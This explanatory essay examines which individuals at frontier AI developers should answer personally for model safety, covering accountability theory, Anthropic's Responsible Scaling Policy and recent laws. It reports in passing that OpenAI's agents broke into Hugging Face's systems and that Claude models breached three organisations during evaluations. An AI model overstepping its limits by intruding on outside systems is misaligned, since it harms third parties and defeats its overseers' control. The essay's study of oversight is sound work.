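# Who at an AI developer should be personally responsible for safety

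## What does it mean to hold one person responsible for an AI model's safety?

Personal responsibility for AI safety means that a named individual at an AI company, and not only the company itself, has to answer for whether its models are safe. The question mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Two kinds of decision at these companies can hurt people outside them. A release decision makes a model available to outsiders. An internal deployment decision puts a model to use inside the company, including in tests and research, before any release or without one. For example, during an internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Slabe recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026).

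Both kinds of decision can pass through several people. A research lead directs the work that produces the model. A safety team tests the model for dangerous abilities and designs safeguards. The chief executive runs the company and can normally order or stop a launch. Directors sit on the board, which appoints the chief executive and oversees the company. Some developers also have trustees, who belong to an outside body with some power over the board, such as the power to elect directors. An accountable person is whichever of these people must answer, with personal consequences, for whether the company met a defined safety duty.

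### Doing the task, answering for it, being liable for it

Suppose a developer's written procedure requires staff to test whether a new model can break into a hospital's computer network before any release. An engineer on the safety team runs the test on a version of the model without tools, because the version that can browse the web and execute code is not ready that week. The head of safety signs a report that describes the testing as complete, the chief executive approves the launch, and the company releases the version with tools. A month later, extortionists use it to shut down a hospital.

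The engineer's task was an example of what Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, call role-responsibility, the jobs and duties that come with a position. They propose that a fair assignment should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. By that measure, the engineer may have done her job badly, or the job may have been impossible. If her manager told her to test the full product and to finish before it existed, the problem was the assignment.

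The head of safety is answerable for a model's safety even when other people did the work. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor, who has to explain and justify what happened, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) use this definition to argue that any scheme must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. A developer that announces that it takes responsibility for safety has specified at most who is accountable. Cooper and colleagues also note that people can be held accountable for harm they didn't cause, because of their place in the hierarchy or their ability to explain what happened. The head of safety may therefore have to explain to the board, or to a regulator, a test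 that she didn't work on.

Liability is exposure to a legal sanction, whether punishment or an order to pay compensation. The hospital might sue the company, which can owe damages as an employer if an employee committed a civil wrong in the course of her work. Whether the head of safety personally owes anything depends on whether she had a legal duty and breached it. Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm and having a legal duty as necessary but not sufficient for liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people frequently conflate responsibility with liability, and so overlook answerability, which can exist where courts have no role.

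Confusing the three tends to hurt whoever was closest to the accident. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they point to well-documented engineering failures at Uber, which prosecutors did not charge. In the hospital case, the driver's counterpart is the engineer, whose name is on the test log.

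Nobody can pass responsibility on to the model, because AI systems are not legal persons anywhere and the dominant view among philosophers is that they are not moral agents either. Some philosophers think that autonomous systems create a new kind of gap in responsibility. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that this supposed gap reduces to older problems about groups of people, and *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces it to fragmented institutions. If they are right, finding out who is responsible means examining the developer's organisation.

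### What can happen to the person, and how much fault it takes

Personal consequences differ in who imposes them and what they achieve. A prosecutor can bring a criminal case, which may end in a fine or prison and publicly condemns the conduct. A victim can sue for damages, though in practice the company may pay them on its officer's behalf (indemnification). A regulator can fine an individual if a statute gives it power over individuals. A court or regulator with the necessary power can ban someone from holding a similar office, which protects the public from a repeat even if the person has no money to lose. An employer can withhold a bonus, demand repayment of one, or dismiss the person. These sanctions need no new law and can come quickly, but the company must be willing to impose them, and only the board can impose them on a chief executive.

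How much fault must someone prove first? Lawyers distinguish four standards, and the head of safety's signature can illustrate all of them.

- Intent: she knows that the version with tools went untested and writes "complete" in order to deceive the board.
- Recklessness: she suspects that the testing has a serious hole and signs anyway, to keep the launch date.
- Negligence: she never checks which version the engineer tested, though a reasonable person in her post would have.
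- Liability without fault, or strict liability: the harm and its connection to the defendant are enough, however careful the defendant was.

Negligence will be a large part of any realistic case. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Following common industry practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but this tug still fell short of its duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse the missing hospital test merely by showing that its rivals skip it too.

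Negligence can also carry heavy criminal penalties. Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia under which officers face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death at work. Strict liability is harder to justify as a basis for punishment. Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public-welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties, though it has upheld convictions of senior officers who neither took part in a violation nor knew of it. The case for strict liability is stronger in civil law, where the aim is to compensate the victim. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed it for frontier developers because he considers their work an abnormally dangerous activity, like keeping wild animals.

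### The company and the people in it

Entity liability falls on the company, while individual liability falls on a person inside it. The company usually has far more money than any employee, so it is better placed to pay compensation, and it can rewrite its own procedures. A court can also restrain a convicted company, for example by ordering it to withdraw a model or run a compliance programme under supervision. Individual liability is meant to influence people as they make decisions. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine on the company, and the executive who wanted the early launch date may have left by the time it is paid. Personal liability gives that executive a reason to ask which version of the model engineers tested.

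Existing rules on corporate crime fit AI badly because they attribute a person's acts to the company. American law holds a corporation responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their work and for its benefit. English law requires a senior manager to have acted within his or her authority. Slabe points out that both require a human actor with a guilty mind, and an AI agent that breaks into a server is not one. He therefore proposes a new corporate offence. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company developed and deployed the system, with internal use counting as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions.

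That offence would not make any individual liable. Slabe replies that a corporate conviction still harms the officers' careers and reputations. This seems only partly right. In the hospital case, the head of safety's reputation suffers if outsiders learn that she signed the report, but a trial of the company need not establish that she did.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson has argued for decades that neither organisational nor individual liability is enough on its own. If the law punishes only organisations, Thompson writes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), either all the members are equally to blame or all go free, whatever each of them did. If it pursues only individuals, it may punish people who could not have prevented the outcome. It may also settle for a leader who "takes responsibility" and suffers little for it, and stop looking for the people who actually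 erred.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected two usual responses, blaming the person at the top and blaming the whole group, and preferred to examine each person's part.

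Under his test, a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and to the extent that they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explains why many excuses based on these conditions fail. The chief executive in the hospital case might say that the board would have replaced him with someone willing to launch. If that excuse works for him, it also works for the replacement, and so on until nobody is responsible. He might also say that he did not know about the untested version. Thompson requires only that an executive should have known that slips of that kind were likely, as they are when everyone has strong incentives to finish fast, and not that he foresaw the particular slip. People who say "I had no choice" generally mean that the available choices were unpleasant, and in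 this case one available choice was to launch without the tools.

How many people are responsible depends largely on how one describes the outcome. Dozens of people, including the extortionists, share responsibility for the harm to the hospital, but only a few are responsible for the fact that no one tested the version with tools. This is a good reason to hold a person accountable for a defined duty rather than for "safety" at large. Thompson concedes, however, that after an investigator has given every individual their due share of blame, the damage may still exceed what those shares add up to.

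Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She observed that the most visible cause of a software mishap is often far from where someone made the decision. She found many hands at four levels: no one in a company controls every development decision; separate groups of engineers write separate modules; programs depend on other programs; and hardware faults mix with software faults. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, extend the list to machine learning. One group frames the problem and chooses the data, another designs and trains the model, another evaluates it, and another monitors it in use, and the work often returns to an earlier stage. Many teams also build on models that many people at other companies helped make.

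This name covers two different situations, one in which no individual is at fault and one in which an individual is at fault but nobody can prove it.

*The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) defines the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility, meaning that no individual is at fault. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a later book by van de Poel and others discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines it more precisely as a case where one can reasonably hold the collective responsible, but none of its members.

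A decision procedure alone can create such gaps. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) model a yes-or-no decision as a branching tree. They hold a person responsible for the outcome if, at some point on the path to it, that person could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did. If a committee of three decides on a launch by majority in a secret ballot, no member can guarantee either result, so no member is responsible whichever way the vote goes. Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see the earlier moves, a procedure has no such gaps if and only if every path through it contains a point at which one person can settle the matter either way. They call this an elected dictatorship.

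A chain of approvals ensures that someone is responsible for a dangerous release. If the head of safety, the chief executive and the board must each agree to a launch, any of them could have stopped it, so all three are responsible when it goes ahead. But each can then blame the others. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, show that when people decide in turn, this problem can also be avoided only in an elected dictatorship, and that with two people, one of them must be able to dictate the result from the start. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) considers factories that each choose a lake to pollute without knowing what the others have chosen, and concludes that simultaneous choice is probably the worst arrangement for enforcing individual responsibility.

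These theorems are exact, but they rest on a thin idea of responsibility, since only the power to prevent the outcome counts in the basic model. A chief executive who relied on a false test report had that power and may still be blameless. For cases with hidden information, Naumov and Tao therefore add the requirement that the person knew how to prevent the outcome. The gap in the majority vote is also open to question. Porter and colleagues recommend a test that defines a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. If all three members vote to launch, any two votes are sufficient and each vote is necessary to a pair, so every member is a cause. All three are then candidates for blame, while under the formal model none of them is. This fits Thompson's refusal to excuse people because others would have done the same.

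When someone is at fault but nobody can prove it, the problem is a lack of evidence. The abstract of *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* similarly separates the difficulty of identifying who is to blame from a misalignment of control. In the hospital case, somebody knew that the version with tools had not been tested, but the messages that would show this are inside the company. Kierans and colleagues argue that opacity about testing and governance at many AI labs already makes it hard to establish liability after harm occurs. Some of the confusion may be deliberate. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites work by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues suggesting that industry actors may strategically involve many parties in AI supply chains. Cooper and colleagues are fairly hopeful, at least about harms that arise from reused models, and regard tracing those harms as a solvable technical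 challenge.

Investigators can themselves create a gap in the proof of who was responsible. The commission on the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and its report used vague phrases such as "information was not shared". Thompson objects that readers could not tell from this which posts to redesign to prevent a repetition, and his objection holds even for readers who don't want to punish anybody.

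Better records and a burden of proof on the company, as in Slabe's proposed offence, help when someone's fault is hidden, but not when no one had a duty to breach. For those cases, Thompson recommends naming overseers in advance, whose job is to watch how the organisation works and to change it or press for changes. If they neglect the job, everyone knows whom to blame. He admits the irony that this increases the number of people involved, though the new people have more precise duties. An overseer also has to be independent and well informed. These requirements can conflict, because knowledge of how an organisation really works comes largely from years inside it and from friends among its staff.

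## Who decides whether a model is released, on paper and in practice?

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a document that describes how the company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and that 11 other companies had published their own by March 2026. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is worth reading closely because it identifies two people who make the final decision, and because Anthropic publishes a log of the changes. The policy binds only Anthropic, and other developers may divide the decision differently.

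### From draft to approval

Anthropic's main approval procedure applies to its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each one covers all the models that the public can use and some that only staff can use. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a Risk Report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and write a draft.
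2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outside experts for comments as well.
3. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any plans to develop or deploy models that depend on it.
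4. They promptly send their decision, the Risk Report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an outside body that can appoint a majority of the board, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* explains.

In the ordinary case, then, the directors and trustees learn of the decision after two executives have made it.

The one exception is that the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if a marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead with a release. Anthropic uses this term for an argument that the model adds little to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

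Who must approve a Risk Report can depend on whether a comparison with a rival's model plays a "major" role in it. Suppose a new Anthropic model can help attackers find flaws in hospital software, and a rival's model, which anyone can download, is nearly as good at it. The experts could write a draft that relies on Anthropic's safeguards and mentions the rival's model in a supporting paragraph, and two executives could approve it. Or, from the same facts, the experts could concede that the safeguards are weak and rely on the comparison, and then the board and the trust would have to agree. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy, so the officer would presumably decide whether the comparison plays a major role. The officer is also one of the two executives who can approve a report when it doesn't. The directors would still see the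 report and could object, but perhaps only after the company had acted on it.

Risk Reports also don't coincide with launches. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. The four steps don't apply to these analyses, and the policy lists no equivalent steps for them. It does give the Responsible Scaling Officer a general duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions", but it doesn't define "relevant". If Anthropic launches a model two months after a Risk Report that didn't cover the planned launch, the officer's approval is the only one the policy clearly provides for.

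*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes what Anthropic told investors in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team analyses abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case, and may delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this process. But Sharma has to turn to the Responsible Scaling Policy to identify the people who decide.

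Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, reviewed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, and suggested that the company could require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. They thought this would add little burden and meaningfully increase accountability. Anthropic has not added such a rule in the four versions since. The rule would close the gap between Risk Reports and launches, at least for the most capable models, and directors could no longer say they had learned of a dangerous release only afterwards.

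### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish holds the post, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, a syndicated news story of November 2026. Anthropic expects the officer to approve decisions, interpret the policy, propose updates as needed, check that major contracts are consistent with the policy, oversee how the company carries it out (including whether the work gets enough resources), and deal with reports that someone has broken it.

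The advantage of putting these duties in one post is that the board knows whom to ask if Anthropic launches a model without an adequate risk assessment. The person in that post can't easily reply that the contract, the budget or the meaning of the rule was someone else's responsibility. This resembles Thompson's recommendation to name an overseer in advance, with precise duties.

The officer helps make the decisions whose compliance he oversees. If an engineer believed that McCandlish had approved a launch based on an incomplete test, McCandlish would be investigating himself if he were the only person who received complaints. To avoid this, Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and choose a recipient other than the officer. The alternatives include at least one executive who does not report to him. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient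 must be a director. The board also gets quarterly updates on all complaints, substantiated or not.

The Responsible Scaling Policy has no matching rule for a complaint about the chief executive, who makes the same determination. Anthropic has a separate policy on reporting and retaliation, which it expanded in February 2026, so the omission may matter less than it seems. Still, an engineer who suspects that the chief executive pushed a launch through has no assurance under the main policy that a director will read her complaint.

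The policy does not specify who appoints the officer, who can dismiss him or whom he reports to, so his independence from the chief executive is unclear. McCandlish is unusual for a safety officer because he is also a co-founder of the company. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, are two of the seven co-founders whose jointly held share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A founder is probably harder to push aside than a hired safety manager, but he also shares ownership and a long history with the person he may need to refuse. A successor from outside the founding group would have the same formal duties but might be in a much weaker position.

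### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's policy gives the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the officer together, which seems to mean that either can block a Risk Report by refusing to approve it. If people are responsible for whatever they had the power to prevent, both would then be responsible for a bad approval. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, so if the officer refuses and the chief executive insists, it is unclear whether the plan fails, goes to the board, or goes ahead with the objection on file. Sharma has a similar worry about disagreements among management, the board and the trust, and advises investors to ask how the company would resolve them.

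Under the policy, the board has a formal veto only when the comparison with competitors plays a major role, though company law gives directors wider powers over a chief executive. The trust has the same veto, and the rest of its influence comes mostly from its power to elect directors. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

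Several other groups can object to a release but cannot stop it. Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who may raise concerns if they think the public version hides something important. Until version 3.4, the complete report went to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive for such a large group, especially as the company grew. The change means fewer employees can notice when an executive has approved a weak argument.

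Outside reviewers usually receive the Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and they have 30 days to comment publicly. They may criticise the reasoning, the redactions and Anthropic's conduct. The company hopes eventually to have their review finished before the board and the trust see the report. An external review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, or if the trust asks for one. The trust gained the powers to require a review and to approve the choice of reviewers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates.

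Roughly once a year, a separate third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not review the substance of its decisions. The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the officer signed a Risk Report, but would have no reason to assess whether they should have signed it.

The table shows who does what under version 3.4, and where the text leaves a gap.

| Decision | Who prepares it | Who approves it | Who else has a part | What the text leaves open |
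|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, ordinary case | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust receive it after approval | What happens if the two disagree |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on a comparison with competitors | Internal experts | Chief executive, officer, board and trust | Outside reviewers, in some cases | When the comparison's role counts as "major" |
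| Launch between Risk Reports | No one named | Officer, for "relevant" decisions | The public gets an analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Which decisions are "relevant" |
| New internal use between Risk Reports | No one named | Officer, for "relevant" decisions | The next Risk Report reviews the decision, if the model is in scope | Who judges that the model poses much greater risks |
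| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic, in consultation with the board | Trust | | Who at Anthropic makes the selection |
| Change to the policy | Chief executive and officer | Board | Trust, in consultation | What happens if the trust objects |

### Models that only staff use

A procedure that began at release would miss some of the most serious decisions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when no launch was planned. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

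Anthropic's policy covers internal deployment, though mostly after the fact. A Risk Report must include an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose risks well beyond those of the models in an earlier report, either because it might pursue its own goals in a high-stakes setting or because it might automate research. Any model that carries out large-scale research with full autonomy automatically meets this condition. If Anthropic starts using such a model between two Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of its determination. The next Risk Report must explain how the company made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

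Williams and Freund considered the coverage of internal models a meaningful step forward, because a model can be dangerous before its public release, and they knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. But the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater, not when staff start using the model. The policy does not specify who makes that determination.

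Responsibility for evaluations is even harder to assign. Somebody sets up a misconfigured test, and presumably somebody else agrees to run it, but Anthropic's policy does not require a named person to approve the set-up of a risky evaluation beforehand. The officer's duty to approve "relevant" development decisions could arguably extend that far, but a co-founder seems unlikely to check the network settings of each test. A head of evaluations might be better placed to answer for the set-up, but the policy gives no such person a defined duty.

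Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a related complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's record on regulation. Calvin says the frontier compliance framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet its legal obligations, is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's promises about internal models exist mainly in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it adopted voluntarily and can amend.

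Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger internal controls for when AI systems do much of the research themselves. These would limit what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with a model. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone, but it plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. The logs might also help an investigator establish who started a test and who knew about it, if they record approvals and the company agrees to hand them over.

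### How the judgements have gone

Anthropic's first versions of the policy seemed to leave less to individual judgement. The company described them as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards in place, and many readers took this to mean that it would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 dropped that language because, Anthropic said, a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic still promises to delay in certain situations, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, and it remains free to pause whenever it chooses.

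This change considerably affects personal responsibility. An executive who goes ahead without the safeguards visibly breaks a rule that requires a pause, but under the present policy a pause mostly depends on someone deciding that it is warranted, so an executive who decides otherwise has exercised judgement. The contrast is limited because the older versions had an escape clause about competitors. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

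Anthropic had a lot of room for judgement even before the change. On 10 February 2026, it announced that it had concluded Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the point at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write a case explaining the risks from models with goals of their own and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule the threshold out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a more demanding one and removed the obligation to write the case.

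The episode suggests that whoever can rewrite the policy has as much influence over a release as whoever applies it. The timing doesn't prove that anyone changed the rule to escape it, and Anthropic had a respectable argument for the rewrite, which was that onerous consequences gave the company a reason not to admit it had reached a threshold. Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that because the company can change the policy at any time, the arrangement depends entirely on trust in Anthropic. That seems a little too strong, since the directors have to agree and the public can see each change. But the directors would be approving proposals from the two people the policy is supposed to constrain.

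A larger judgement followed in the autumn. The threshold that replaced AI R&D-4 concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the difference.

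In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration, which is fairly serious for a document that two named executives had to approve as adequate.

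On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its investor filing that it had now determined it met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the determination is about where the research is heading. He found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

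The filing and the relevant passage of the policy use only "we", without naming who made this determination. Because the officer decides how to apply the policy, it was most likely McCandlish, perhaps with Amodei, but this is an inference.

An external review is compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that it concludes has crossed the automation threshold. In November the company concluded that its research as a whole had met the threshold, through the part of the threshold's definition that concerns the pace of progress. It is unclear whether that makes any particular model highly capable. One could argue that it must, since otherwise the part about pace would never trigger a review, or that it can't, since Anthropic has assessed its newest released model and found that it falls short. The officer has the authority to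 choose between these readings, and his choice could decide whether outsiders must examine the next heavily redacted Risk Report. The trust could ask for a review in any case.

McCandlish answered METR publicly. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly, NDTV reports. He also defended the company's redactions, which prevented METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. He argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

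This is fairly full answerability, because a named officer gave his reasons and outsiders with inside knowledge could dispute them. But McCandlish chose what to respond to, and the evidence for the November determination includes forecasts that the public can't see. Anthropic had made it easier for outsiders to disagree in October 2026, a few weeks before his reply. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes how it gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to that of its own risk assessors, with the right to publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. These evaluators may well discover that an executive has approved a bad Risk Report, but they can't reverse the approval.

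### When the safety judgement costs money

Anthropic has held back a model, Claude Mythos, to its own disadvantage. Amodei cited the delay as one example of the company's good faith in his reply to Calvin's criticisms, and Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list involved substantial sacrifice. But Amodei evidently supported the delay, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the Responsible Scaling Officer wanted to hold back a model and the chief executive wanted to launch it.

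Sharma, who advises the OECD on AI risk and accountability, imagines a chief executive who has promised customers a delivery date and reserved the computing capacity, while the safety team asks for more time to test. He thinks a company should decide in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to put their name and reasons on record before the release, so that the chief executive cannot release the model first and explain later. He also wants the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the effect on executives' pay, before the board approves a launch. The officer's right to refuse means little if a delay of that length would cause a financial crisis.

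Sharma's last demand is for clear consequences when managers bypass a safeguard. Anthropic's policy gives little detail on these. The company promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates a report of a breach, and it must promptly notify the board if the breach involves a material safety risk. The policy does not mention dismissal, loss of pay or any other penalty for the chief executive or the officer. Both must make a decision and share it with the board and the trust, but the directors and the law determine what either would personally lose by getting it wrong.

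## What do AI laws and bills say about individuals?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws for frontier developers that place the duties on the company. If Anthropic ignored its own published safety procedures, a regulator could fine Anthropic under those laws, but not Amodei or McCandlish. Chinese regulators can fine managers personally, though mainly for breaches of data and network security. In the United States, two senators have proposed a bill that one of them says could send the heads of AI companies to prison, though the published terms only weakly support that claim.

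### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a chemical weapon or escapes human control. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that explains how a developer can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does.

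Each signatory of the safety and security chapter promises to assign four responsibilities within its organisation:

- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. The code suggests giving it to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents. The suggested owners are the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, who then assign parts of it to the managers below them.
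- Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking on them. The code suggests an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance means telling the board whether the whole process is adequate. A head of internal audit might do this, with outside auditors where appropriate.

Regulators presume that a company has kept this promise if it follows the suggested assignments, but the company may choose other assignments that suit its structure. It must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power to do their jobs.

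Under the suggested pattern, a head of research who wants to train a larger model has to manage the danger it creates, and an executive who has no model to launch oversees her. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does some of both jobs.

Nobody in the four roles is personally liable under the code or the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The head of research might lose her job over a breach, but the Commission cannot fine her under the Act for neglecting a responsibility her employer assigned her. An investigator could still use the written assignment to see which executive was supposed to manage the risk.

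### California's abandoned perjury clause

SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came close to becoming law. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut their models down, and designate senior staff to ensure that employees complied. Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California.

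The start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Opponents warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. Wiener correctly replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie.

The critics had a better argument about what the officer would be swearing to, because honest experts could disagree about whether any developer had met the bill's standard. At that stage, the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. An officer who signed in good faith would probably not have been convicted, but might still have been investigated.

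The clause would also have missed some guilty people. Suppose the head of safety in the hospital case knowingly writes a false report, and the chief technology officer believes her and signs the certificate. Neither has committed perjury, because he believed what he signed and she didn't swear to anything. The clause would have worked best against an executive who knew the truth, and it would have given a less scrupulous executive a reason to avoid learning it.

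In August 2024, Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones. The same amendments changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and dropped a proposed state agency. The amended bill would still have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance and the company to designate responsible senior staff.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, even though the threat of prison had been removed from it. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, he argued that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security" and did not distinguish enough between uses of AI. Meta, OpenAI and industry groups had opposed the bill, while many prominent AI researchers supported it.

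### What California and New York require now

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use of their models. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law does not require the developer to name a responsible executive or have an officer sign anything.

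A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework. If it publicly repeated the head of safety's claim that the testing was complete, California's attorney general might be able to seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company would pay that penalty, and the woman who wrote the false report would owe the state nothing under SB 53.

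The law may affect individuals more through its rules on internal complaints. A large developer must give staff who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. So California already requires part of the quarterly board updates that Anthropic promises. These updates don't make directors liable, but they make it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

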